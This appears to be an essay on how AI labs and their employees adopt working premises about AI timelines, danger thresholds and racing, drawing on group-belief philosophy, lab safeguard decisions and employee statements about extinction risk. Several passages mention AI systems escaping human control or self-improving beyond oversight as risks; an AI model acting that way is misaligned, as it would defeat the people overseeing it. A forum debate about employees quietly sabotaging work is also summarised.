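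These figures are invented, and they don't account for the chance that safeguards fail. If safeguards prevented only half of the damage, the threshold for preparing them would double to 0.2. At Ruth's credence, they would have to prevent more than a third of the damage to be worth preparing. The second calculation also treats her credence as fixed, but a lab that hurries may bring automation forward. That would make the premise more likely to come true without making hurrying a better idea.

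Accepting the premise outright also carries a risk. Ruth puts the probability of automation within two years at 0.3, but the team treats it as settled once it starts to fill in the plan. The team would then pay up to 100 to avoid a loss of 100, when by Ruth's credence avoiding it is worth at most 30. If the only safeguards that worked cost 50, the team would buy them even though they aren't worth the price by her forecast. So she can use the premise for the many small choices that follow from the plan, but should go back to 0.3 when a single item becomes expensive.

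The threshold of 0.1 should not affect what Ruth believes. In *The pragmatic hypothesis testing theory of self-deception and the belief/acceptance distinction*, Lynch (2022) discusses a theory that people need more or less evidence to believe something depending on how bad it would be to be wrong. He argues that the theory probably describes acceptance. If the damage in Ruth's example rose from 100 to 1,000, the threshold would fall to 0.01, but she would have learned nothing about how fast AI is progressing, so her credence should stay the same.

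She may not have a credence as exact as 0.3, and might instead say "somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5". That is precise enough for these two decisions, because the whole range lies above 0.1 and below 0.8. If preparing cost 35, she would need a more exact number. Lennertz (2022), in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, argues that a person in this position accepts a claim about the probability, much as she might accept any other premise.

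Lennertz discusses a pair of bets offered to someone whose credence that it will rain tomorrow ranges from 10% to 80%. One bet pays $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains, and the other does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a $5 profit, but a person who judges the first bet as if rain were 80% likely and the second as if it were 10% likely will turn both down. A team could easily make this mistake if two members each handled one bet. Agreeing on a single probability would prevent it, even if nobody could say why they had picked 40% over 50%.

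### What labs have done

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind base their safety plan on five assumptions, and they give evidence and practical consequences for each.

| Assumption | Some of the evidence | What they do because of it |
|---|---|---|
| Current methods, which use large amounts of computing power and data for learning and search, remain the main route to advanced AI | Computing power in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024, and no rival approach shows similar promise | Design safety measures for models that developers train this way |
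| AI abilities will not stop at the human level | AI already beats the best people at chess, Go and predicting the shapes of proteins | Use AI to help supervise AI |
| Nobody knows the timing, and it could be soon | Forecasts vary widely, and between 2022 and 2023 the even-odds date in surveys of AI researchers moved from 2060 to 2047 | Prefer measures that a lab can add quickly |
| AI that does research could make progress accelerate | Some economic models allow it, though estimates of the returns to software research are inconclusive | Expect to hand more safety work to AI |
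| Abilities grow without large jumps, relative to the computing power and effort that go in | Large jumps are rare in fields where many people are working hard on the same measure | Test each generation, and leave much more powerful systems for later |

People need acceptance much more for some of these assumptions than for others, since Ruth could simply believe the hedged ones about timing and acceleration. Shah and colleagues support caution about forecasts by citing Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

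The assumption about current methods is firmer. Shah and colleagues believe these methods are the most plausible route to highly capable AI, but they also argue that nobody can develop an effective plan for reducing the risks without a basic model of how people will build AI. Bratman's soldier has the same kind of practical reason for assuming that he will survive the day.

They also consider what happens if they are wrong. If progress with current methods stalls, much of their research will lose its relevance, but the dangers it was meant to prevent will shrink too. If a different method takes over, many of their plans will no longer be appropriate and they will have to rethink the whole approach. The second error is more serious, and they mostly respond that it looks unlikely.

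Anthropic and OpenAI have made decisions that closely resemble Ruth's first one. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a stricter set of protections, called AI Safety Level 3, meant to stop people from stealing the model or using it to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic wrote that it had not yet determined whether the model required them. It had judged that its previous model did not, but it explains in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it prepared them anyway because it expected later models to be more likely to need them.

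The protections increase the computing needed to run the model, sometimes block legitimate questions and include more than 100 security controls. Anthropic evidently thought these burdens small next to the harm from a weapon. It also said it might remove or adjust the protections if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold.

Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run programs for its user. The company decided to treat it as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do so and was taking a precautionary approach. An OpenAI researcher quoted by Fortune (2025) couldn't say for sure that the model could enable a novice to cause such harm,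 but he believed that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, recommends OpenAI's decision to apply the precautionary rating without definitive evidence as a model for other developers. OpenAI gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same rating.

In 2026 OpenAI extended the approach to computer hacking. The *GPT-5.2-Codex System Card* had placed that coding model below the company's High threshold for cybersecurity but said OpenAI expected its models to cross the threshold soon. In February 2026 OpenAI treated the next one as High. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, the company again had no definitive evidence that the model was capable enough, but could not rule it out. A month later, the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) announced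 the first general-purpose model with safeguards for High capability in cybersecurity.

"We cannot rule it out" is a weak standard, since a person with a credence of 0.02 could truthfully say it. By the rule for Ruth's first decision, acting on 0.02 makes sense if the damage would cost more than fifty times as much as the safeguards, and for a biological weapon it easily could. These decisions therefore look reasonable, but they are very little evidence of what anyone at either company believed. People who thought there was a 5% chance that the threshold had been crossed would have added the same safeguards as people who were sure it had.

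The same reasoning could justify almost any precaution if someone named a large enough loss, so a precaution's drawbacks need as much attention as the danger. When the possible loss is human extinction, the probability needed to justify a precaution falls close to zero and no longer helps much in choosing between policies. Amodei, who rejects a pause, and Lifland, who wants one, could each call his own policy the precaution.

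### When it stops being reasonable

Suppose a manager at Ruth's company is writing a memo that argues for speeding up the next training run. He notices that the safety team plans on automation within two years and cites this as support, since the team has a reputation for caution. But the team adopted that date for a decision in which a credence above 0.1 was enough, and his argument requires one above 0.8. Ruth supports the safeguards and would oppose the faster run, but her planning date is now being used to argue for both. A note beside the date, giving the team's credence and the decision it was meant for, would have made the mistake harder to make.

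The premise that a model has crossed a danger threshold can likewise be carried from one decision into another where an error could do much more harm. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that it was the company's first model that "hits" High for cybersecurity, as Fortune (2026) reported. Someone who adds safeguards because of that post loses little if it is wrong. A rival developer might instead reason that such a model is already on the market, so releasing another one without safeguards can't add much danger.

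A team also needs to keep testing the premise. Without a test, the team in Ruth's first decision spends 10 on safeguards. Suppose it could run a test that would reveal, early enough to prepare, whether automation was coming within two years. It would then have a 30% chance of needing to spend the 10, for an expected cost of 3, so it should be willing to pay up to 7 for the test. Real tests are much less conclusive, but even a rough one, such as Owen and Bye's attempt to get models to rediscover a training technique, could change Ruth's credence and therefore the case for the more expensive items in the plan.

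Testing is easy to neglect. If accepting a premise on authority means not examining its merits, as it does in Simon's book, everyone on a team can accept the date while assuming that somebody else has checked it. Giving one person the job of checking helps, as does writing down in advance what result would make the team drop the premise. Anthropic did something like this when it said which finding might lead it to remove its protections. Bezos similarly advises people to make most decisions with about 70% of the information they would like, but only if their company is good at noticing and correcting its bad decisions.

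Some premises are hard to test before they matter. For example, if Shah and colleagues are wrong that AI abilities won't jump, they may find out only after the jump.

Acceptance is least appropriate when the premise settles whether to do the work at all. If Bratman's soldier were deciding whether to volunteer for his tour of the battlefield, assuming he would survive would remove the main reason against going.

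When a researcher at an AI lab is choosing between two safety tests, it does no harm to assume that others will build the technology anyway. But if the lab's directors are deciding whether to train frontier models, that premise is most of the argument for doing so, and accepting it for convenience would assume the answer. The usual reasons for accepting a shared premise are that it saves time and lets a team work together, but these are benefits only if the project is worth doing, which is what the directors have to decide.

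Simon sees a related danger in loyalty to an organization. He grants that loyalty is useful, because a fire chief who kept asking whether parks mattered more than fire trucks would soon be unable to run a fire department. But someone in the city has to compare parks with fire trucks, and that person can't take the importance of fire trucks as given. Simon thinks narrow loyalties do more harm the higher a person stands in the hierarchy, because decisions there involve more values from outside the group.

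Bezos also limits his rule. When teams have different objectives and fundamentally different views, he wants them to take the dispute to senior managers quickly, so that it isn't won by whoever has more stamina. His example is Amazon's decision, which many employees thought was wrong, to let outside sellers compete with it on its own product pages.

Ruth can accept her job without being certain of the race premise. She might take the job at a credence of 0.6 if she thought being wrong would do limited harm. She might not need the premise at all if she believes that the company will train its models whether or not she joins and that her tests will make them safer. But she has to make these estimates herself, because she has reason to borrow the team's premises only once she has joined.

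## Can a lab hold a view that its employees do not?

Once Ruth has joined, she works for a company that says "we believe" about premises she doubts. The simplest way to understand that phrase is as a description of what the staff believe. On a *summative* account, a group believes something if and only if all or most of its members do. The philosopher Anthony Quinton held in 1975 that ascribing a belief to a group is always an indirect way of ascribing it to the members. Gilbert and Pilchman report in *Belief, Acceptance, and What Happens in Groups* that Cohen took a similar view but allowed that a speaker might mean only most of the group's official representatives.

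Whether a company believes something can depend on whose beliefs the speaker counts. Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, of whom 1,000 believe the race premise, and ten executives, of whom nine do. The lab does not believe the premise if its beliefs are those of most of its people, but it does if they are those of its key or "operative" members, a version that Brown (2022) also describes.

Margaret Gilbert, who has written about group belief since the 1980s, thinks a group, such as a lab, can believe something that none of its members believe. In one of her examples, Joe says "Lovely day!" to be pleasant, and Karen agrees out of politeness. When Fred grumbles about the weather, Karen tells him that "we" think it's a lovely day. She seems to be right, whatever she and Joe privately think of the weather.

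### A view that nobody in the room holds

The same thing can happen with a premise about danger. Priya, Tomas and Ingrid write the strategy document at Ruth's company, and they have to name the greatest danger from advanced AI so that the company can set its safety budget. Each of them writes down a credence, for each of four candidates, that it is the greatest danger.

| Greatest danger | Priya | Tomas | Ingrid | Average |
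|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals use AI to build a weapon | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| AI systems escape human control | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| A small group uses AI to seize power | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Someone steals the company's models | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

After an hour, none of the three has persuaded the others. Priya suggests theft, everyone's second choice, and the others agree. The document reads, "We believe that the theft of our models is the greatest danger." If a friend asked any of them whether that was true, they would say "probably not".

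On Gilbert's account, the members of a group collectively believe something when they are "jointly committed to believe" it "as a body". A person who decides to go to the shops has a personal commitment, which she can cancel by changing her mind. People form a joint commitment by openly expressing their readiness to be bound together, and after that none of them can normally cancel it alone. Members believe something "as a body" when they act, as far as possible, like the mouthpieces of a single believer. Gilbert called this joint acceptance in an early paper, *Modelling collective belief* (1987).

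Priya may still tell her sister that weapons worry her more. She may also say in a budget meeting, "Personally, I doubt that it's theft." But if she tells the meeting that the company regards weapons as the greatest danger, Tomas can object that the three of them settled the matter on Tuesday. Gilbert counts their standing to rebuke each other as evidence for her account. If three colleagues just happened to share an opinion, they wouldn't owe it to each other to keep it.

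### Is it a belief?

Wray (2001), in *Collective belief and acceptance*, argues that what Gilbert describes is a kind of acceptance, because a group adopts such a view as a means to its goals. Priya's team chose theft because it needed a budget. Suppose that next month a large customer asks for more work on weapons, and the team rewrites the sentence without learning anything new about the dangers. The change would look irrational if the sentence expressed a belief, but not if it was a working premise, since teams often sensibly revise their plans for practical reasons. Other critics add that a group can adopt a view by voting, whereas nobody can believe at will.

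Gilbert and Pilchman reply that acceptance, as these critics define it, must be willed by whoever does the accepting. They imagine six strangers in a train compartment. One says it's too stuffy, and the others murmur agreement. On Gilbert's account, the six now have a collective belief, and having it makes them a group. No group existed a moment earlier to will the belief, so at least some collective beliefs are not acceptances. Gilbert and Pilchman also object that philosophers worked out the distinction between belief and acceptance by thinking about individuals, so it may not apply to the attitudes of groups.

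The train example doesn't help much with labs, which usually exist long before they adopt a house view and adopt it through drafts, meetings and approvals. Gilbert and Pilchman grant that an existing group can will itself to have a view. In their example, the members of a demoralised philosophy department resolve that they need to believe theirs is one of the best in the world. Gilbert thinks the members must still commit themselves to the view. Raul Hakli, one of the critics, answers that this requires nothing special, and he seems to be right, since somebody can say, "We are one of the best," and the others can agree. Wray's description better fits a house view that executives draft and sign.

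Defenders of the summative account can also use Wray's point. *Group Belief*, which defends a minimal version of that account, treats cases in which no member holds the group's view as group acceptance. This preserves the rule that a group believes something only if some member believes it.

This matters because companies also agree to say things they know are false. *Group belief reconceived* (de Ridder 2022) discusses Jennifer Lackey's best-known example, a tobacco company whose directors all believe that smoking is addictive and harmful but jointly agree, for financial reasons, that the company's official position is the opposite. They meet Gilbert's conditions, so on her account the company believes that smoking is harmless. Lackey says that this is a lie, and that an account of group belief should distinguish lies from beliefs. A lab's directors could likewise privately think the danger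 from AI is slight but agree to publish a grave warning because it helps with recruitment.

De Ridder's solution is to also require that each operative member believe the procedure they used is reliable, meaning likely to produce true answers. The tobacco directors fail this test. Priya's team passes if it settled on theft because its members think the average of three informed opinions is better than any one of them, but fails if they picked theft to end the meeting.

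De Ridder accepts that, with this repair, it must be fairly rare for a group to believe something its members don't. If Priya really trusts the average, she has a reason to adopt it herself, and then she no longer thinks weapons are the most likely answer. She can keep her own view only in unusual cases, for instance if she thinks the procedure was sound but gave the wrong result this time. Groups that merely *accept* something their members don't believe could still be very common.

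Townsend (2015), in *Joint Commitment and Collective Belief*, suggests looking at which question the members settled. Priya's team may have formed a belief if it settled whether theft is the greatest danger, but not if it settled whether this would be a good view for the company to have. By that standard, the Google DeepMind researchers' premise of continuity looks more like a belief than a slogan would, since they argue for it from evidence. But outsiders rarely see the meeting, and a document can give evidence for a view that the company chose for other reasons.

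### Who accepts it for everyone else?

Ruth was not in the room with Priya's team, but Tuomela's *Group beliefs* (1992) covers people like her. Members or representatives in the right positions jointly accept a view, which commits all the members to accept it and keep accepting it. In the terms de Ridder takes from Tuomela, Priya, Tomas and Ingrid are operative members and Ruth is a non-operative one, who accepts the view tacitly, or at least ought to. Tuomela distinguishes such views from merely factual group beliefs, which depend on how personal beliefs happen to be spread through the group.

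Gilbert allows for something similar. A group's members can commit themselves in advance to whatever their leader says in a certain role, so they may not know what they are committed to. Ruth could be bound by a sentence in a strategy document she has never opened.

It can be hard to tell when people are acting in their official roles. In July 2026, leading AI researchers signed a letter asking for government support to develop ways to deliberately slow AI development. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic and five of Anthropic's seven co-founders, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*. On a summative account that counts only senior people, these signatures are good evidence of what Anthropic believed. On Tuomela's account, their value as evidence depends on whether the signatories acted as officers of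 the company or for themselves. OpenAI's Twitter account reposted the letter with what looked like an official endorsement, but the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had not signed.

### What does joining commit an employee to?

Suppose the company follows its strategy document and moves Ruth to a project to make its models harder to steal. If she is bound by the house view, she should do that work as well as she would if she agreed that theft was the greatest danger. She may argue for a different priority, but she shouldn't quietly spend the budget on something else. When she speaks for the company, she should give its view or say clearly that she is giving her own.

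Some group views affect members' behavior more than others. Gilbert and Pilchman compare a group that collectively believes smoking is bad with one that believes in the big bang. Members of the first group have a reason to watch their own smoking, while members of the second need only watch what they say. For Ruth, the two-year premise is like the view about smoking, and the race premise is closer to the view about the big bang.

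The commitment may also make a premise harder to test. According to Andersen (2017), Gilbert holds that scientists who are jointly committed to a belief are obliged not to question it. Gilbert used this to explain how outsiders can help a science change, but Andersen disputes this explanation, citing the history of a famous mathematical proof. A doubter inside the group can still preface an objection with "personally", but a junior employee may not want to do that in every meeting. This is another reason to make checking a premise somebody's job, since that person can do it without seeming disloyal.

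All this assumes that Ruth is a party to the commitment. Shapiro (2011), in *Massively Shared Agency*, complains that philosophers have modelled shared action on equals who sing duets or paint a house together and all want the project to succeed. Armies and large companies depend on authority and on many people who don't share the goal. A conscript can dig a trench without being committed to winning the war. Similarly, an engineer could keep a lab's computers running for the salary, under a commitment that other people made.

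In early 2026, people on an online forum argued about which description fits OpenAI's engineers. *OpenAI employees*, a post objecting to the company's new contract with the US military, argued that its staff had no duty to resign at once but did have a duty to stop doing good work, for instance by overlooking bugs. One critic replied that employees had agreed with whoever hired them to work in OpenAI's interests, and that they let their colleagues assume every day that they were on the same team. Another commenter, who felt loyal to colleagues but not necessarily to the company, answered that employees agree to do certain work for pay.

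The critic pointed out that some companies make a vision part of hiring, as SpaceX does with going to Mars, and expected that Altman had done the same at OpenAI. The other commenter thought that companies try to select people who share their vision and to instil it in employees, and perhaps require it of executives, but that a rank-and-file engineer has no ethical duty to adopt it.

Much of this disagreement disappears once acceptance is distinguished from belief. A job can reasonably require an engineer to work from the company's premises but not to believe them, because she can decide how she works but not what she believes. An engineer who thinks OpenAI's vision is mistaken and fixes the bugs anyway has done what she agreed to do. One who pretends not to see them has not, whatever she believes, and several commenters thought that she should resign instead. Another commenter took the middle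 position that doing no more than the job requires is probably justified if the employer is evil, but planting flaws in the code is not.

The post's author also argued that if there was an implicit contract, OpenAI's leaders had broken it first, by turning a charitable project into a profit-seeking one that works for the military. This defence applies to people who joined for the original mission, but not to someone who joined for the salary and has received it.

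The answer probably differs from person to person, and even from premise to premise for the same person. Ruth said yes in the meeting where her team agreed on its two-year calendar, so she is a party to that agreement. If nobody ever asked her to endorse the race premise, she may work under it without being a party to it.

### Can a company act on premises its staff reject?

*Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, a 2025 forum post, argues against relying on conscientious employees to make a lab behave conscientiously, even though the lab needs their cooperation. In its simplified example, a company must choose between a 10% chance of destroying the world, with no benefit if it doesn't, and the certain loss of 20% of its market share. For a company that cares only about money, the end of the world is no worse than bankruptcy. If market share stands for the company's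 value, the gamble loses 10% of that value on average and the safe option loses 20%. The company should therefore gamble, although every employee might prefer the safe option.

The post describes several ways this could happen without anyone planning it. One is selective hiring. Suppose applicants' estimates of the risk are spread evenly between 0% and 20%, and the company hires only people whose estimate is below 5%. The staff's average estimate is then 2.5%, a quarter of the applicants' average, even though every employee is sincere. Another way is to divide information between teams, so that nobody knows enough to see the danger.

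The employees don't reject the premise that the gamble is safe enough in either case. In the first, they believe it, so the company believes it too, even on a summative account. In the second, they may believe it or may never have considered it. In both cases, a company can act on a *false* premise with its staff's agreement, or at least without their objection.

The post's remaining main example does show a company acting against what its staff believe. Suppose everyone thinks the gamble is reckless, but the company dismisses anyone who refuses to help. Each employee can reason that a replacement would do the same work, so refusing would achieve nothing. They all comply, and the company takes a risk none of them would have chosen. The author admits this reasoning is too simple, because replacements are usually less skilled and replacing people causes delay, and therefore advises people not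 to comply with things they oppose.

The argument shows that such a company is possible, which is all its author claims. Whether real labs are like this is much less clear. An OpenAI employee replying as leogao guessed that selective hiring was "very real", because many people who worry about human extinction refuse to join the company and others leave under stress. But leogao doubted that divided information had mattered much so far, and said that people didn't really get fired for caring about extinction, apart from one complicated case. These are one insider's impressions, but they suggest that the mechanism requiring unwilling staff is the weaker one.

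Another reply to the post suggested instead that employees accept the gamble because they believe the race premise. In this account, they often think their own company's survival makes the world safer, because a leading lab can argue for good policies and take precautions that a replacement wouldn't. The commenter found this reasoning sensible for people who know their company will use its power well, but worried that so many people at so many different labs believe this of their own. Employees of two rival labs can't both be right that theirs is the more responsible one.

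Many employees may simply have no settled view for the company to override. When another commenter asked how people who work together every day could disagree so widely about extinction, leogao thought it was normal, and asked whether the average Amazon employee has strong opinions on the future of delivery drones.

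## Do lab employees believe their employer's risk premises?

Some lab employees have settled views about human extinction, and several people at Anthropic stated theirs publicly in September 2026. A listener can't tell from the words alone whether "AI could kill everyone" is the speaker's belief or a premise they accept for work. Cohen's and Bratman's marks of belief suggest what other evidence to look for.

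### Five tests

People keep their beliefs outside work, so an outsider could check whether an employee also relies on the premise there. Ruth's colleague, who gives the two-year premise 90%, ought to hesitate over a mortgage that only a research salary could repay. The test is much weaker for the danger premise. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade will probably still need her pension, so she should keep paying into it. A colleague who puts the chance at 1% should do the same, so their pension contributions wouldn't show who holds which estimate.

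People who accept a premise without believing it may state it in meetings but give different odds in private. Randomized response is a survey technique for questions that people might not answer honestly. Each employee tosses a coin privately. If it lands heads, she says "yes", and if it lands tails, she says truthfully whether she believes the premise. A "yes" then doesn't reveal what any one employee believes, but the total can be used to estimate how many believe the premise. If 70% say yes, about 50 points come from heads and the other 20 from the half who got tails, so about 40% of the staff believe it. No lab seems to have published a survey like this. Such a survey would also force a "yes" or "no" from people who have planned around a premise for a year without ever making their own forecast.

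Someone who accepts a premise only for a task can drop it when the task ends, but a belief should change only with evidence. If Ruth's colleague left for a bank and his estimate fell from 90% to 40% within a month, with no news about AI in between, his job had probably been keeping it high. But a new job often brings new evidence. People who join a lab see models that the public hasn't seen, and their forecasts may rise for that reason.

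Someone who still holds the premise after leaving the lab probably believes it, since she no longer needs it for planning. However, the public hears mostly from former employees who kept the view, because those who quietly stop worrying don't write posts about it. Still holding the premise also doesn't show how she came to believe it, since a view she gradually drifted into at work could outlast the job.

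The strongest evidence that lab employees believe the danger premise comes from those who give something up because of it, but it is evidence only about them. Suppose an outsider thinks an employee is equally likely to believe the premise or only accept it as a working assumption, and that 60% of believers and 40% of accepters would voice it at a conference. Hearing her voice it should raise the outsider's estimate that she believes it from 50% to 60%. Now suppose that 2% of believers would resign in protest and give up a lot of money, but only 0.1% of accepters would. If she resigns, the estimate should rise from 50% to about 95%. If she stays, it should fall only to 49.5%. These figures are invented, but whenever protest resignations are rare, they are almost no evidence about the thousands who stay.

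### Danger premises

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had trained models for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade ends, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly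 bad, and that more senior employees are generally more concerned. He was posting in a personal capacity (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). A third colleague, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

All of them said that AI *could* kill everyone. If Hubinger's credence is a little above 10%, he thinks extinction is unlikely but that the chance is far too high. Someone with a credence of 2% could also sincerely say that AI could kill everyone, because "earnestly" describes how serious the speaker is, not how probable the event is. Coxon's deadline was the end of the decade, only a few years away, while Hubinger's figure was for the next ten years. In a follow-up post quoted by Queally (2026), an Anthropic researcher added that the risk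 from present models is low, and that the worry is superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself.

Hubinger's number is still better evidence of belief than a slogan would be. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that it was a personal estimate, not a company forecast. His job at Anthropic didn't require him to have one.

Axios reports that sceptics instead accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour them over smaller rivals. Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, describes a similar suspicion that such warnings are meant to make the products seem all-powerful. The timing is consistent with these suspicions, since both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion,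 according to Nolan.

The charge fits Coxon badly. He left Anthropic after four months, and employees own no shares until they have stayed for six, so he left with none, as he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He does still own shares in OpenAI, which would gain if frightening talk raised the value of the whole industry. But he had just said publicly that neither company was acting responsibly, which he would be unlikely to do if he wanted to promote his shares. He may have wanted attention, and he got more than 100 million views, but most likely he meant what he wrote.

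Fortune (2026) quotes two journalists who criticized Coxon for giving no specifics. Taylor Lorenz accused him of spreading fear without proof of negligence, and Ian Krietzberg said that he had revealed nothing non-public about either company. These are fair complaints about a whistleblower, but vagueness doesn't show that he was insincere. The lack of specifics matters more for his claim about other people. He wrote that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private. If so, they think the odds are worse than they say publicly, the opposite of what we would expect if the warnings were marketing. Because he named none of them, readers can't check this claim.

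Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs, so they gave up less by speaking. Still, their statements are hard to read as advertising. A company that wanted to look powerful might like its staff to say that its product could outgrow human control, but it would benefit less from a safety lead adding that nobody there has a plan for that. A company might also let frightened researchers talk because their fear is useful for marketing, but that would not make them any less frightened.

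Researchers from other labs have made similar statements. In September 2026 the safety nonprofit Palisade Research released videos in which current and former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers said that their fears were sincere and not marketing. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high". Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe of OpenAI said it was anybody's guess whether people would end up curing cancer or dead. Claiming to be sincere proves little, and Palisade presumably looked for people who were worried. But the speakers also said that labs celebrate the people who build new models more than those who urge caution, so they may have lost a little status by speaking out.

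Others kept the view after leaving. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, took part in the project and wants the companies to "just slow down". Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and put the odds of a catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024, complaining that it had put products ahead of safety, and then joined Anthropic. Each of them went on working among people who worry about AI, or became famous for worrying about it, so none of these cases cleanly shows whether the view would last without social or professional reasons to hold it.

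### The July letter

The largest body of evidence is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July letter about tools for slowing AI development. Willison (2026) reports that 1,324 lab employees had signed it by 2 August. The signers see "a real risk" that AI's abilities will accelerate beyond people's capacity to understand or control them.

The letter doesn't mention extinction. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi praises this because it lets people sign without endorsing any particular view of the danger. Nate Soares, who thinks the danger is extreme, complained that the phrase "emerging risks" lets the public think of recent hacking incidents while signers think of something much worse.

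The signers' comments, which akrolsmir (2026) copied on the first day in *Pacing the Frontier*, show that people with different views of the risk accepted the same wording. David Clyde of OpenAI was afraid of every path he could see that didn't include a negotiated slowdown soon. Michael Tontchev of Meta expected superhuman AI within three to ten years and thought the means of controlling it were not on track. But Nate Kratzer, also at Meta, thought good outcomes were the most likely, and Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't believe the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that a careless slowdown could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned attempt to a panicked one.

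So the signatures are good evidence that more than a thousand employees take loss of control seriously, but poor evidence of how likely they think it is. Someone who puts the chance at 3% could sign for the same reason Ruth prepares safeguards.

Signing also carried little risk. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Dario Amodei signed it, so an Anthropic employee who signed was agreeing with her boss. However, 267 of the first 1,134 signers were anonymous. Perhaps they expected trouble or just wanted privacy, but they weren't signing to promote themselves.

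The computer scientist Andrew Trask compared the signatures with the number of staff each company had on LinkedIn, as thezvi reports.

| Company | Staff on LinkedIn | Signers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about 5,600 | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | about 10,500 | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | about 10,200 | 199 | 1.9% |

Trask counted the signers on the letter's first day, and the staff numbers are rough. The count also doesn't show what the other 96% think. Some non-signers disagreed with the letter, and others were on holiday, never sign petitions or hadn't heard of it. The share of Anthropic's staff who agree with it could be 15% or 90%.

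### Race premises

The letter's signers say that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, which is half of the race premise. They don't say that a careful lab does good by staying at the front, which is the half that justifies working at such a lab.

Coxon described how his colleagues at Anthropic take that second step. He wrote that they understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first", because they believe that no rival will be as responsible and that Anthropic therefore has the best chance of working out how to build such systems safely. According to Nolan, Marks cited commercial pressure as well as the fear of "less responsible" competitors.

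Coxon believed much of this. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reports an interview in which he called Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI and said he didn't think it was cutting corners, though he feared the race would make it do so later. He also thought the labs could agree on limits, starting with restrictions on AI that improves itself. He told Axios there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. So he and the colleagues who stayed could agree that Anthropic was the most careful lab but disagree about whether the others would race regardless of what Anthropic did.

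Asking employees what they would do if rival labs stopped would be more revealing than asking whether they believe the labs are in a race. Someone who builds AI because others will build it anyway should want to stop if the others do. An Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable gave this kind of answer in an online discussion in 2025. The employee wrote that the work was probably good on balance, because Anthropic in particular should have influence, but that speeding AI up was a cost. If large fractions of the staff at other labs felt the same, the employee would probably quit. The employee was only predicting their own behaviour, but the premise plainly matters to their conclusion, and they could say what evidence would overturn it.

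An OpenAI employee in the same discussion supported making AI more capable without relying on the race premise. This person thought that dangerous superintelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity, but that the odds of it killing or disempowering people in the next few decades were tiny, so making AI more capable seemed a good way to help people.

The signers at other companies disagreed about the race too. Alex Zhao of OpenAI thought American labs could coordinate fairly easily and that the real threat was an arms race with China. His colleague Dylan Moore wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced. Michael Thiessen of Google thought China had shown it wanted to cooperate on safety. Swante Scholz, also at Google, worried that his own company was contributing to the race.

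The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave the fullest account of one employee's reasons for joining a lab in November 2025, shortly before he started at Anthropic. He estimated a double-digit percentage chance that AI would destroy humanity's future, and a serious chance that Anthropic would cause or contribute to that. He thought the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence was that somebody else might build it anyway, and that in a wiser and better coordinated world no company would be allowed to try.

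He thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, since he felt worse about a world without it, but he was less sure than he would have liked. He also said this didn't decide whether he should join, because he could do good work at a company that was harmful overall. His explanation, one of the most careful anyone has given for joining a frontier lab, therefore depends only partly on the race premise.

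Carlsmith also believed he was substantially more worried about AI escaping human control than the median Anthropic leader or employee. He expected to give that danger more weight than they did relative to others, such as AI-powered authoritarianism, and thought he might push harder for regulation. He hadn't started work there yet, so his estimate of the median was an outsider's impression. If he was right, the typical employee was noticeably less worried than the people who later made the headlines.

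### Method premises

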